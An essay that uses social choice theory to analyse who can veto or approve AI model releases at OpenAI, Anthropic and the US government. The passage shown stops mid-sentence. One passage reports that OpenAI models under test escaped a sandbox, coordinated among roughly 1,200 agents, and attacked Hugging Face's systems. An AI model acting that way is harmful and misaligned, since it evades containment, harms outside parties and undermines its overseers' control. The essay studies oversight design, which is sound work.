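# Vetoes, Supermajorities and Gatekeepers in AI Oversight: What Social Choice Theory and Legislatures Show

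## Rules that favour one outcome or one decider

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' votes, preferences or judgments into a single decision. Economists, political scientists and mathematicians developed it mostly with elections and legislatures in mind, but its results apply to any group decision, including the many involved in overseeing artificial intelligence. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) list the collective choices at each stage of an AI system's development, starting with whether anyone should build and deploy the system at all. They note that a small number of people currently make most of the consequential choices.

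People who design AI oversight often want something other than a plain majority vote. They require several parties to sign, demand far more than half the votes for a change, or let a safety committee stop a release. Each of these rules favours some outcome or some body. Legislatures have long used all of them, and theorists have proved a good deal about their effects.

### A board with three options

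Suppose a company board of nine members must decide what to do with a newly trained AI model. The board can hold the model back (h), make a restricted release (r) to a few hundred vetted customers, or make it available to everyone in a general release (g). Each member ranks the three options from best to worst, and a voting rule turns the nine rankings into a decision.

A voting rule has *anonymity* if it treats all voters alike, so that the result stays the same when any two members exchange ballots. It has *neutrality* if it treats all options alike, so that exchanging the labels h and g on every ballot exchanges them in the result and changes nothing else. A simple majority vote between h and g has both properties.

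Now suppose that g needs six of the nine votes, and that the model stays in the building if g gets fewer. This makes h the *default*, the outcome if the board reaches no decision (also called the "status quo" or "reversion point"). If five members vote for g and four for h, h stands. If every ballot is reversed, h still stands, whereas a neutral rule would switch the outcome. The rule is still anonymous, because any six members can release the model.

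The six-vote requirement is a *threshold rule*, or "q of n" rule, under which an option wins if at least q of the n voters support it. A threshold rule is called a supermajority rule when q is well above half of n, and a unanimity rule when q equals n. On this board, the threshold applies only to leaving h.

Any six members are also a *decisive group*, a set of voters who get their way between two options whenever they all agree, whatever the others want. A *veto* is the power to stop one option from beating another. Four members who dislike g can together veto it, because at most five votes remain in its favour. In general, if q of n voters can pass a proposal, n − q + 1 can block it, so a threshold of eight lets two members block a release and a threshold of nine lets any single member block it. *Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting* (2014) points out that, with an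 odd number of voters, simple majority is the only threshold rule under which the groups that can pass a proposal are exactly the groups that can block it.

A rule can also give a veto to named people. Suppose three of the nine members form a safety committee, and no release can go ahead if the committee objects. This rule breaks anonymity because the result depends on who casts each vote. Whether it also breaks neutrality depends on which decisions the committee can veto. If the board needs the committee's consent both to hold back and to release, the rule still treats h and g alike. If the committee can stop g from beating h but cannot stop h from beating g, it has a *one-way veto*, and the rule breaks both conditions. A safety committee normally has a one-way veto, which lets it prevent a release but not force one.

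| Rule for choosing between h and g | Anonymity | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | kept | kept |
| g needs six of nine votes, otherwise h | kept | broken |
| Any single member can stop g | kept | broken |
| The committee can stop either option | broken | kept |
| The committee can stop g only | broken | broken |

### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May showed how little room there is for a board that wants to be even-handed in every respect. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that for two options simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. Write each member's vote D as 1 for g, −1 for h and 0 for an abstention, and write the board's result f in the same way, with 0 for a tie. The conditions are then:

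- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible pattern of votes.
- Anonymity: rearranging the votes among the members leaves the result as it was.
- Neutrality: reversing every vote reverses the result, so f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).
- Positive responsiveness: if g is winning or tied and one member moves towards g, then g wins. The same goes for h.

To prove this for the board, suppose one member abstains, the other eight split evenly between g and h, and the rule picks g. If every vote is reversed, neutrality requires the result to become h. But there are still four votes on each side and one abstention, and by anonymity only the counts matter, so the result must also remain g. This is a contradiction, and the same argument rules out h, so the result must be a tie. If the abstainer then votes for g, positive responsiveness makes g the winner at five to four, and g still wins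 as more votes move to it. By neutrality the same holds for h, so the rule must be majority rule.

None of the conditions is redundant. For each one, Hansen (2009), in lecture slides that borrow May's title, gives a rule that violates it but meets the others. Counting one member's vote twice violates only anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for one particular option violates only neutrality. Requiring unanimity for either option, and declaring a tie otherwise, violates only positive responsiveness, because one changed vote no longer settles a tie.

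That last rule belongs to a larger family. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, states a version of the theorem with a weaker fourth condition, under which extra support must never hurt an option but need not break a tie. The rules that meet its conditions are threshold rules with the same q, above one half, for both options. They treat the options equally but deadlock whenever neither side reaches q. This suits a release decision poorly, because a deadlock leaves the model at h. In practice, a symmetrical threshold therefore favours caution. A committee veto over both options has the same effect. Even plain majority voting needs a way to resolve ties, and Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, notes that the two common remedies each give up a condition: letting the status quo win a tie breaks neutrality, and giving the chair a casting vote breaks anonymity.

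May's theorem, which some people read as an argument against vetoes and supermajorities, seems to show only that the bias in these rules needs a justification. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* makes this point about a three-fifths requirement for new spending, which privileges the decision not to spend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of a jury, where a presumption of innocence may justify treating the two verdicts differently. May identified what a biased rule gives up, but whether the bias is worthwhile depends on what the board is deciding.

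### Why designers want bias

Some decisions cannot be reversed. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies, but a company that withholds them can still publish later. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, analysed repeated votes between staying, which is reversible, and leaving, which is not. In each period, every voter knows whether leaving would benefit them in the short run, and the share of voters who would benefit rises and falls. Staying has an option value because it keeps the choice open. A planner who cared about average welfare would therefore leave only once the share of short-term winners reached one half plus that option value, so the simple-majority threshold of one half is too low.

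They also found that a group can rush into an outcome nobody wants. Even when everyone agrees that it would be best never to leave the status quo, voters who expect the others to leave soon see little point in waiting. A high enough supermajority requirement removes this possibility, and a threshold that is too low can do far more harm than one that is too high. But they acknowledge that a supermajority requirement can be particularly harmful when change is likely to be an improvement, since it may preserve the status quo for a very long time. Someone who expects large benefits from an early release would press this point.

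Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, likewise found that a supermajority rule is optimal when voters are still learning about an irreversible project. But a supermajority rule can also make voters less cautious, so that they immediately approve a project that would have been postponed under simple majority rule. A likely reason is that waiting is less attractive when the project would need a supermajority to pass later.

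The argument that supermajority rules protect minorities is older, and weaker than it looks. According to *When Should the Majority Rule?*, supermajority rules for legislation protect the interests of legislative minorities, though arguably not their rights. Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 58*, conceded that such rules might shield particular interests and slow down hasty measures, but he rejected them because "the power would be transferred to the minority" when the general good called for action, and in an emergency that minority could "extort unreasonable indulgences". McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, goes further, arguing that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule because it makes an unfavourable outcome as easy as possible to overturn. This is a serious objection to supermajority rules for ordinary legislation, but it has much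 less force against a rule that guards an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, because a later majority cannot undo it.

Unequal stakes are a reason to break anonymity instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that total utility is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to how much the voter stands to gain or lose.

A company may sincerely promise to withhold any model that fails a safety test, then find the promise hard to keep once the model is finished and a competitor is close behind. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and their best-known example is a central bank that promises low inflation and is later tempted to break the promise. Dal Bó's *Supermajority voting rules* shows that a supermajority requirement can ease the problem, because it biases the committee towards the existing policy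 while still allowing a change if enough members see the need. With the right threshold, a randomly chosen committee acts like a central banker picked for an unusual dislike of inflation. In this analysis, voters who choose their own voting rules by simple majority will choose such a threshold, so a biased rule may be what the majority wants.

### Two options, and then a third

When the board chooses only between h and g, any of these biases may seem too cautious, but none makes the rule inconsistent. The board may require eight votes of nine for a release, give the safety committee a one-way veto, or do both. Every pattern of votes still leads to one definite answer, and there is no other comparison for that answer to contradict. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem does not apply, because it requires at least three options.

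With three options even simple majority gets into difficulty. Shrink the board to three members with these rankings:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h | r | g |
| 2 | r | g | h |
| 3 | g | h | r |

Member 1 thinks less exposure is always safer. Member 2 likes a cautious start but thinks shelving the model would be a waste. Member 3 objects to giving a powerful tool to a few hundred chosen customers, and would rather give it to everyone or no one. So h beats r with the votes of members 1 and 3, r beats g with those of members 1 and 2, and g beats h with those of members 2 and 3. This is a *cycle*, in which every option loses to another. On the board of nine, if three members hold each ranking, each vote would go six to three.

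May had hoped to build up the group's choice among many options from majority votes on pairs. Hansen recounts Arrow's objection that this works only if the pairwise results form an order, which they do not here. Replacing h by r, r by g and g by h on every ballot gives the same three rankings, held by different voters, so a rule with both anonymity and neutrality has to declare a three-way tie. May's conditions also no longer pick out a single rule with more than two options, since Arrow observed that plurality voting and adding up ranks both satisfy them. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) singles out one rule, Minimax, but other extensions of the theorem arrive at other rules.

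Three members can rank three options in 216 combinations of strict rankings, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proportion grows with the number of voters and options, but cycles can become much rarer if opinions depart even slightly from pure randomness. They disappear if preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options lie along a line and each member likes an option less the further it is from that member's favourite. If everyone saw h, r and g simply as steps towards openness, nobody would rank r last, and an odd-numbered board voting by simple majority could not cycle. A cycle is possible here because member 3 ranks r last.

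A default at h would settle the three-member cycle quickly enough. But a bias can also create a cycle where majority rule had none. Go back to nine members, with six votes needed to leave h and a simple majority for the choice between r and g:

| Number of members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | g | r | h |
| 1 | r | h | g |
| 3 | h | r | g |

Nobody ranks r last. Five members rank g first, so g wins under simple majority. Under the cautious rule, g gets only five votes against h, so h stands. But r gets six votes against h and wins, and g then beats r by five to four. The board therefore reaches in two steps the general release it refused in a direct vote. The single member in the middle row voted for the restricted release and gets their worst outcome. If this member foresees this and votes against r, the board stays at h, although six of the nine members prefer the restricted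 release.

A designer could fix the rule by also requiring six votes to leave r, and in this case the board would then stop at r. But somebody would have to set a threshold for every pair of options and decide which option is the default after each step. These questions don't arise when a board has only two options.

Third options are hard to keep off the agenda. A staged release is one, and so is a general release with an added safeguard, which some members may prefer to both h and g. Delay also adds one, though less visibly. Before the 2016 referendum Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for Brexit, warned that a narrow win for Remain would be "unfinished business". In response, Moldovanu and Rosar studied a rule under which either side must win by a set margin or the voters try again. Each ballot still offers two choices, but the group has three possible outcomes: leave, stay for now, or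 stay for good. In their analysis, the extra outcome helps because it removes some of the worst results of simple majority. A board that votes to hold a model back "until the next evaluation" adds the same third outcome, often without meaning to.

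## Who can stop a model release today

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, alone or with one colleague, and other bodies can halt, approve or advise on the release. Unlike the nine-member board, neither company counts votes among equals, but each arrangement still amounts to a voting rule. Four facts describe it: who proposes a release, who can block it, what happens if nobody acts, and who can change the rule.

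### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the equity and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and agreed not to object in return for commitments. Most of the current rules come from two documents, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

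At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging whether a model is safe to release. But the group only advises. The decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or to someone acting in his place (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks. It can also halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Without the power to stop such a model, the committee could only check whether staff had applied the thresholds correctly.

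When the choice is between holding a model back (h) and releasing it generally (g), the model goes out if the chief executive approves and the committee does not stop it. Each therefore has a one-way veto, meaning that either can block the release but neither can force it. If a restricted release (r) is also possible, the committee can also rule out only g by insisting on safeguards, such as limiting the model to vetted customers. The chief executive then chooses between r and h. The committee cannot force r, because the chief executive may prefer to withhold the model.

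The memorandum does not make clear whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee does nothing. One paragraph gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which could mean that no model is released until the committee approves it. Another gives the committee authority to halt releases, which could mean that every model is released unless the committee acts. A contract between the foundation and the company presumably settles the question, but OpenAI has not published its terms. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has referred in court testimony to a "final review" of models, which suggests that in practice the committee's approval comes before release. The memorandum also does not specify how many committee members must agree to a halt.

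The commitments also require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board) benefits all of humanity. Directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, so they cannot reject a delay because it would cost investors too much. They could still support an early release if they believed it served humanity best.

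The foundation's board gave the committee its powers and can change them, but it must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change. It must also give at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a charter amendment that takes away its sole right to appoint directors. Notice gives the attorney general time to negotiate or go to court, but not a veto, because the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent. The foundation does have vetoes over the company, which needs the foundation's written approval to rewrite the mission, sell itself or issue new shares that vote on directors. Neither OpenAI nor the California Attorney General can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

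### How the committee has worked so far

The fullest outside assessment comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. In September 2026 it reported that every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The two states had required a second foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring. That month the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so all but two of its directors appear to sit on both boards. The committee's members all work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

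The committee has nevertheless used its power. Testifying in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody at the company pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or why the committee objected. The testimony shows that the veto is real, but not whether the committee could hold out against a company that badly wanted to go ahead.

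A veto over releases also does not cover what happens before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was still training and testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment, and had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate with one another, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". When the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

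Nobody was proposing to release these models, so the committee could not use its power to halt a release. It also oversees how OpenAI develops models and could perhaps have intervened on that basis. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

The thresholds are another weak point, because OpenAI writes them itself. The company last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so the framework does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also contains no safeguards for models at its highest risk level, "critical", because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra might have reached it in hacking ability. The company paused some training and promised new safeguards, but the framework still lacked them when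 OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

In May 2026 OpenAI had also published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Of OpenAI's two documents, California can enforce only this one, through penalties under SB 53. It is the weaker of the two because it mostly covers models released outside the company and omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are good enough.

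### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote |
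| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

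Anthropic created the trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company, to protect its public purpose. The trust elects four of the seven directors. Public investors can vote for the other three, but the founders' share gives the founders enough votes to decide who fills those seats.

The founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes in a general shareholder vote. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to cast them, so any four can settle the outcome. If no majority forms, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide the outcome (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, it receives 60% of the total vote.

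This share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, fewer people are needed to control it as founders leave. With three left, two would be a majority and could cast 50.1% of the general vote.

### How secure the trust's majority is

The trust has four of the board's seven seats but can fill only three of them entirely on its own, one short of a majority. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch, the fourth director has a "designated" status. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of the employees.

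Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires that committee's members to be independent directors, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption for companies controlled by a single holder. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees' limited vote could therefore decide who controls the board.

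In October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was also empty. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others: chief executive Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The LessWrong contributor loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties on the board. If the board had split this way over a release, Dario Amodei's vote would have decided the outcome. The trust can therefore lose its majority through a vacancy, without any change to the rules.

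Even a secure majority would not give the trust a veto over releases. In its S-1, Anthropic expressly denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees had a right to advance notice of certain major board actions, which let them object early but not block anything (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for even the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

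Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trust can do this indirectly, because it chooses most of the board that supervises management. To stop a particular release, the directors it chose would have to persuade the board to overrule the chief executive, or the trustees would have to replace directors until the board was willing. Either could easily take longer than the release.

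Much then depends on who the trustees are. In October 2026 four of the five seats were filled: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz sees them as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Such a trust might be quick to notice that executives had ignored a procedure but slower to dispute a technical judgment about a model.

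### How Anthropic decides on a release

The release decision falls under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company describes as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the danger. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, make the final judgment on these assessments and on the plans that follow from them.

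Before each release, a Frontier Red Team also checks the model for abilities that would help cyberattackers. Anthropic may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. The nine-member board has similar options, but at Anthropic two executives choose among them. The company's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of two directors elected by the trust, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Sharma says the committee helps oversee safety and mentions no power to halt a release.

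The trust does get a veto in one case, when Anthropic relies on the "marginal risk" argument that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk. Both the board and the trust must then approve the Risk Report, so on paper either can stop the company from going ahead.

Accounts differ on what triggers this rule. In Sharma's account, it applies only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, it applies even if the decision rests only partly on that argument. The difference matters because a company in a close race can nearly always point to a competitor's model. If the two executives decide whether the rule applies, they can avoid the veto by justifying their plans on other grounds. Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic obtains the approvals before it proceeds,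 and how the company would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust.

The trust gained some influence over the evidence in April 2026. It can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI, an external review is compulsory if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the published report. A model can count as highly capable if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In an amended S-1 in November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A critical review could embarrass the company, but the two executives would still make the final judgment.

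Anthropic's policy also no longer requires it to pause by default when a model crosses a danger threshold, though the company can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Earlier versions committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, so a model without the required safeguards would have had to wait. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now publishes safety recommendations for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

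Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a promise to try to keep to its recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles a unanimity rule for restraint, since any one of those developers can release Anthropic from the promise by going ahead, the reverse of a safety committee's veto. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026, though some changes were minor.

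Anthropic's directors have more room to consider money than OpenAI's, who must leave shareholders' finances out of safety decisions. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its commitments to buy computing power had reached $895.4 billion. Many of those bills would presumably continue during a pause. Sharma therefore recommends that companies calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, so they know whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis.

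Outside investors have little power to enforce the arrangement. To sue over a breach of the trust agreement, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the votes outside the trustees' and founders' special shares for a year, and must keep them until the case ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, such a stake would be worth many billions of dollars. Enforcement therefore depends mainly on the trustees, the company and the founders' holding company, which don't have to meet this test.

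### The US government

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, so under it the government can examine a model but not block its release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

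The government has a one-way veto that it can use even after a release. It moved Anthropic's models from g to h, and OpenAI's from g to r. If it does nothing, a release stands. Such a veto works only while a company keeps the model on its own servers, and comes too late once the weights are public. The veto's limits are also hard to see from outside. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

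Dario Amodei wants a formal check before the release stage. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike a veto over releases, a veto over training could address dangers like the Hugging Face attack.

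However, Amodei opposes a general pause. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a sign that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other developers do not, but that it considers the other measures useless unless the whole industry adopts them. In its scaling policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties judge whether each developer has made an adequate safety case for its systems. If developers needed a favourable judgment before they could proceed, the default would become h, and a regulator's silence would hold a model back.

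The table compares the present rules with Amodei's proposal. Its fourth column assumes that the company's executives want to go ahead.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who else can block | If the other body does nothing | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI release | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Unclear from the published terms | The foundation's board, with notice to California's attorney general |
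| Anthropic release, ordinary case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, by overruling management; the trust only through its choice of directors | The release goes ahead | Anthropic |
| Anthropic release that relies on marginal risk | The same two executives | The board or the trust, by refusing to approve the Risk Report | The release should wait | Anthropic |
| US government, since June 2026 | The company | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The release stands | The administration |
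| Amodei's proposal, for training | The company | The government | Training probably goes ahead | Congress |

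## What the impossibility theorems say once neutrality is dropped

The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic all favour some outcome or some decider. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies to them because it does not assume neutrality, though people often take it for a result about fair elections.

### Arrow's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their standard form. For the board choosing between holding back (h), a restricted release (r) and a general release (g), they are:

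- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of the members' rankings.
- Social ordering: the result always ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the board.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the board's verdict on two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
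- Non-dictatorship: no member's strict preferences automatically become the board's.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five conditions, which do not include neutrality. Independence requires a rule to be consistent on each pair of options taken separately, so the board may use one procedure for h against g and a different one for r against g. Neutrality is much stronger because it would require the same procedure for both. The five conditions don't include anonymity either. They rule out a dictator, but a rule without one can still treat members very unequally.

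The theorem therefore covers supermajority rules and committee vetoes. The cautious rule from the first section, with six votes needed to leave h and a simple majority between r and g, meets every condition except social ordering, and it produced a cycle. A default that even a unanimous board could not leave would violate weak Pareto instead. According to *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021), weakening the Pareto condition does little to help.

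### How power over one pair spreads

Suppose h beats g whenever all three members of the safety committee prefer h to g, even if the six members outside the committee all prefer g. The designers want the committee to have no other power and the rule to meet Arrow's first four conditions, but these two aims are incompatible. It follows in three steps that a committee with the power to hold a model back also has a power to release one.

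| Step | Committee's ranking | The other six | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h, g, r | g first, h and r in any order | h beats g (the committee's power) and g beats r (everyone agrees), so h beats r |
| 2 | g, h, r | g above h, r anywhere | g beats h (everyone agrees) and h beats r (step 1), so g beats r |
| 3 | g, r, h | r above h, g anywhere | g beats r (step 2) and r beats h (everyone agrees), so g beats h |

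In step 1, h beats r however the other six rank the two. By independence, the result for h and r cannot depend on where anyone ranks g. So h beats r whenever the committee prefers h to r, which makes the committee decisive for h over r. The same reasoning applies to the other two steps, after which the committee can force a general release against the wishes of all six colleagues. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

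A company can still write a charter that limits a committee's power to one question, and the charter will work as written. But on an unrestricted domain, where members may rank the options in any order, some combinations of rankings will make the board's preferences inconsistent. For example, it might prefer r to h and h to g without preferring r to g.

A veto that only stops g from beating h, leaving the two tied, is weaker than the power assumed here. But if h is the default and wins whenever a release fails, blocking g amounts to choosing h, and the argument applies.

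One more step leads to Arrow's dictator. By weak Pareto, the whole board is decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two members, split it into A and B, and give the members these rankings:

| Members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | h | r | g |
| B | r | g | h |
| Everyone else | g | h | r |

The whole group prefers r to g, so r beats g. If r also beats h, it does so with the support of B alone, which makes B decisive over every pair. If r does not beat h, then h ranks at least as high as r, so h must beat g. Only A prefers h to g, so A is decisive over every pair instead. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves a single member who always prevails.

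### When only strict wins must chain

The argument that there must be a dictator used all of social ordering, including the part about ties. A natural way to relax social ordering is to require only quasi-transitivity, under which strict wins chain but ties need not. If r beats h and h beats g, then r must beat g. But the board may be undecided between h and r, and between r and g, yet prefer g to h. This weaker requirement suits a board on which a tie means that the members have not agreed.

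According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Plott showed that quasi-transitivity is also enough for path independence. This means that if a board divides a long list of options into batches, chooses from each batch and then chooses among the options that remain, the way it made the batches will not affect the result.

However, the rules that survive are unattractive. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014, first circulated in 1969) proved that the only rules satisfying quasi-transitivity and the rest of Arrow's conditions, apart from non-dictatorship, are what Gibbard called liberum veto oligarchies. Under such a rule, there is a fixed group of oligarchs. An option beats another if they all prefer it, but not if even one of them prefers the second. The group can be a single member, which makes the rule a dictatorship, or the whole board.

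The proof starts from the fact that any two decisive groups must overlap in a third. Imagine that six votes out of nine settled every pair. Members 1 to 6 would be decisive, and so would members 4 to 9. Now suppose members 1 to 3 rank the options g, h, r, members 4 to 6 rank them h, r, g, and members 7 to 9 rank them r, g, h. The first six make h beat r, and the last six make r beat g. If wins chain, h must beat g, although only members 4 to 6 want this. Those three would then be decisive over the other six, which contradicts the six-vote rule. (Under that rule g actually beats h, and the board has a cycle.)

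In a quasi-transitive rule, the members shared by any two decisive groups also form a decisive group. Intersecting all the decisive groups therefore gives the smallest one, and its members are the oligarchs. If rankings are strict and an option beats another over an oligarch's objection, the members who supported it would form a decisive group without that oligarch. This is impossible because every decisive group contains all the oligarchs. So each oligarch has a veto over every pair of options and can stop either one from beating the other.

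This rules out a committee with a purely one-way veto. If the safety committee can jointly stop g from beating h, at least one of its members must be an oligarch, and that member can also stop h from beating g. If the board treats its members alike, they are all oligarchs, and one option beats another only if every member prefers it.

### Ruling out only cycles

The next weakening drops the condition on chains and requires only that the rule be acyclic, meaning that it never produces a cycle. Blau and Deb (1977) explain that this condition is of interest because it always allows a choice from any finite set of options. A board that needs to act but doesn't need a full ranking could reasonably settle for that.

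Such a board has to accept ties. If its rule picks a winner for every pair and never cycles, the results form a complete ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies again and one member is a dictator. A board that resolves every deadlock in favour of a fixed default therefore gains nothing from the weaker condition.

Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein found in 1972 that a rule that allows a few ties may still give one voter a veto. Their theorem, as *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) states it, applies to groups of more than three voters. The rule must satisfy weak Pareto, independence and positive responsiveness (the condition from May's theorem under which one changed vote breaks any tie), and its choices must follow from comparisons between pairs. That paper gives the conclusion as a dictatorship, but the conditions only guarantee that one voter has a veto over every pair.

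Suppose that on a board of four, an option wins if member 1 and at least one colleague prefer it, and the result is a tie if member 1 stands alone. Every win has member 1's support, so the wins can form a cycle only if member 1's own ranking does. One changed vote also breaks any tie. Member 1 can block any option but needs an ally to win, and so has a veto without being a dictator.

Positive responsiveness is a lot to ask of an oversight body, since a rule that leaves the members deadlocked across a range of vote counts does not have it. Blau and Deb managed without it by bringing neutrality back. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, state the exact conditions:

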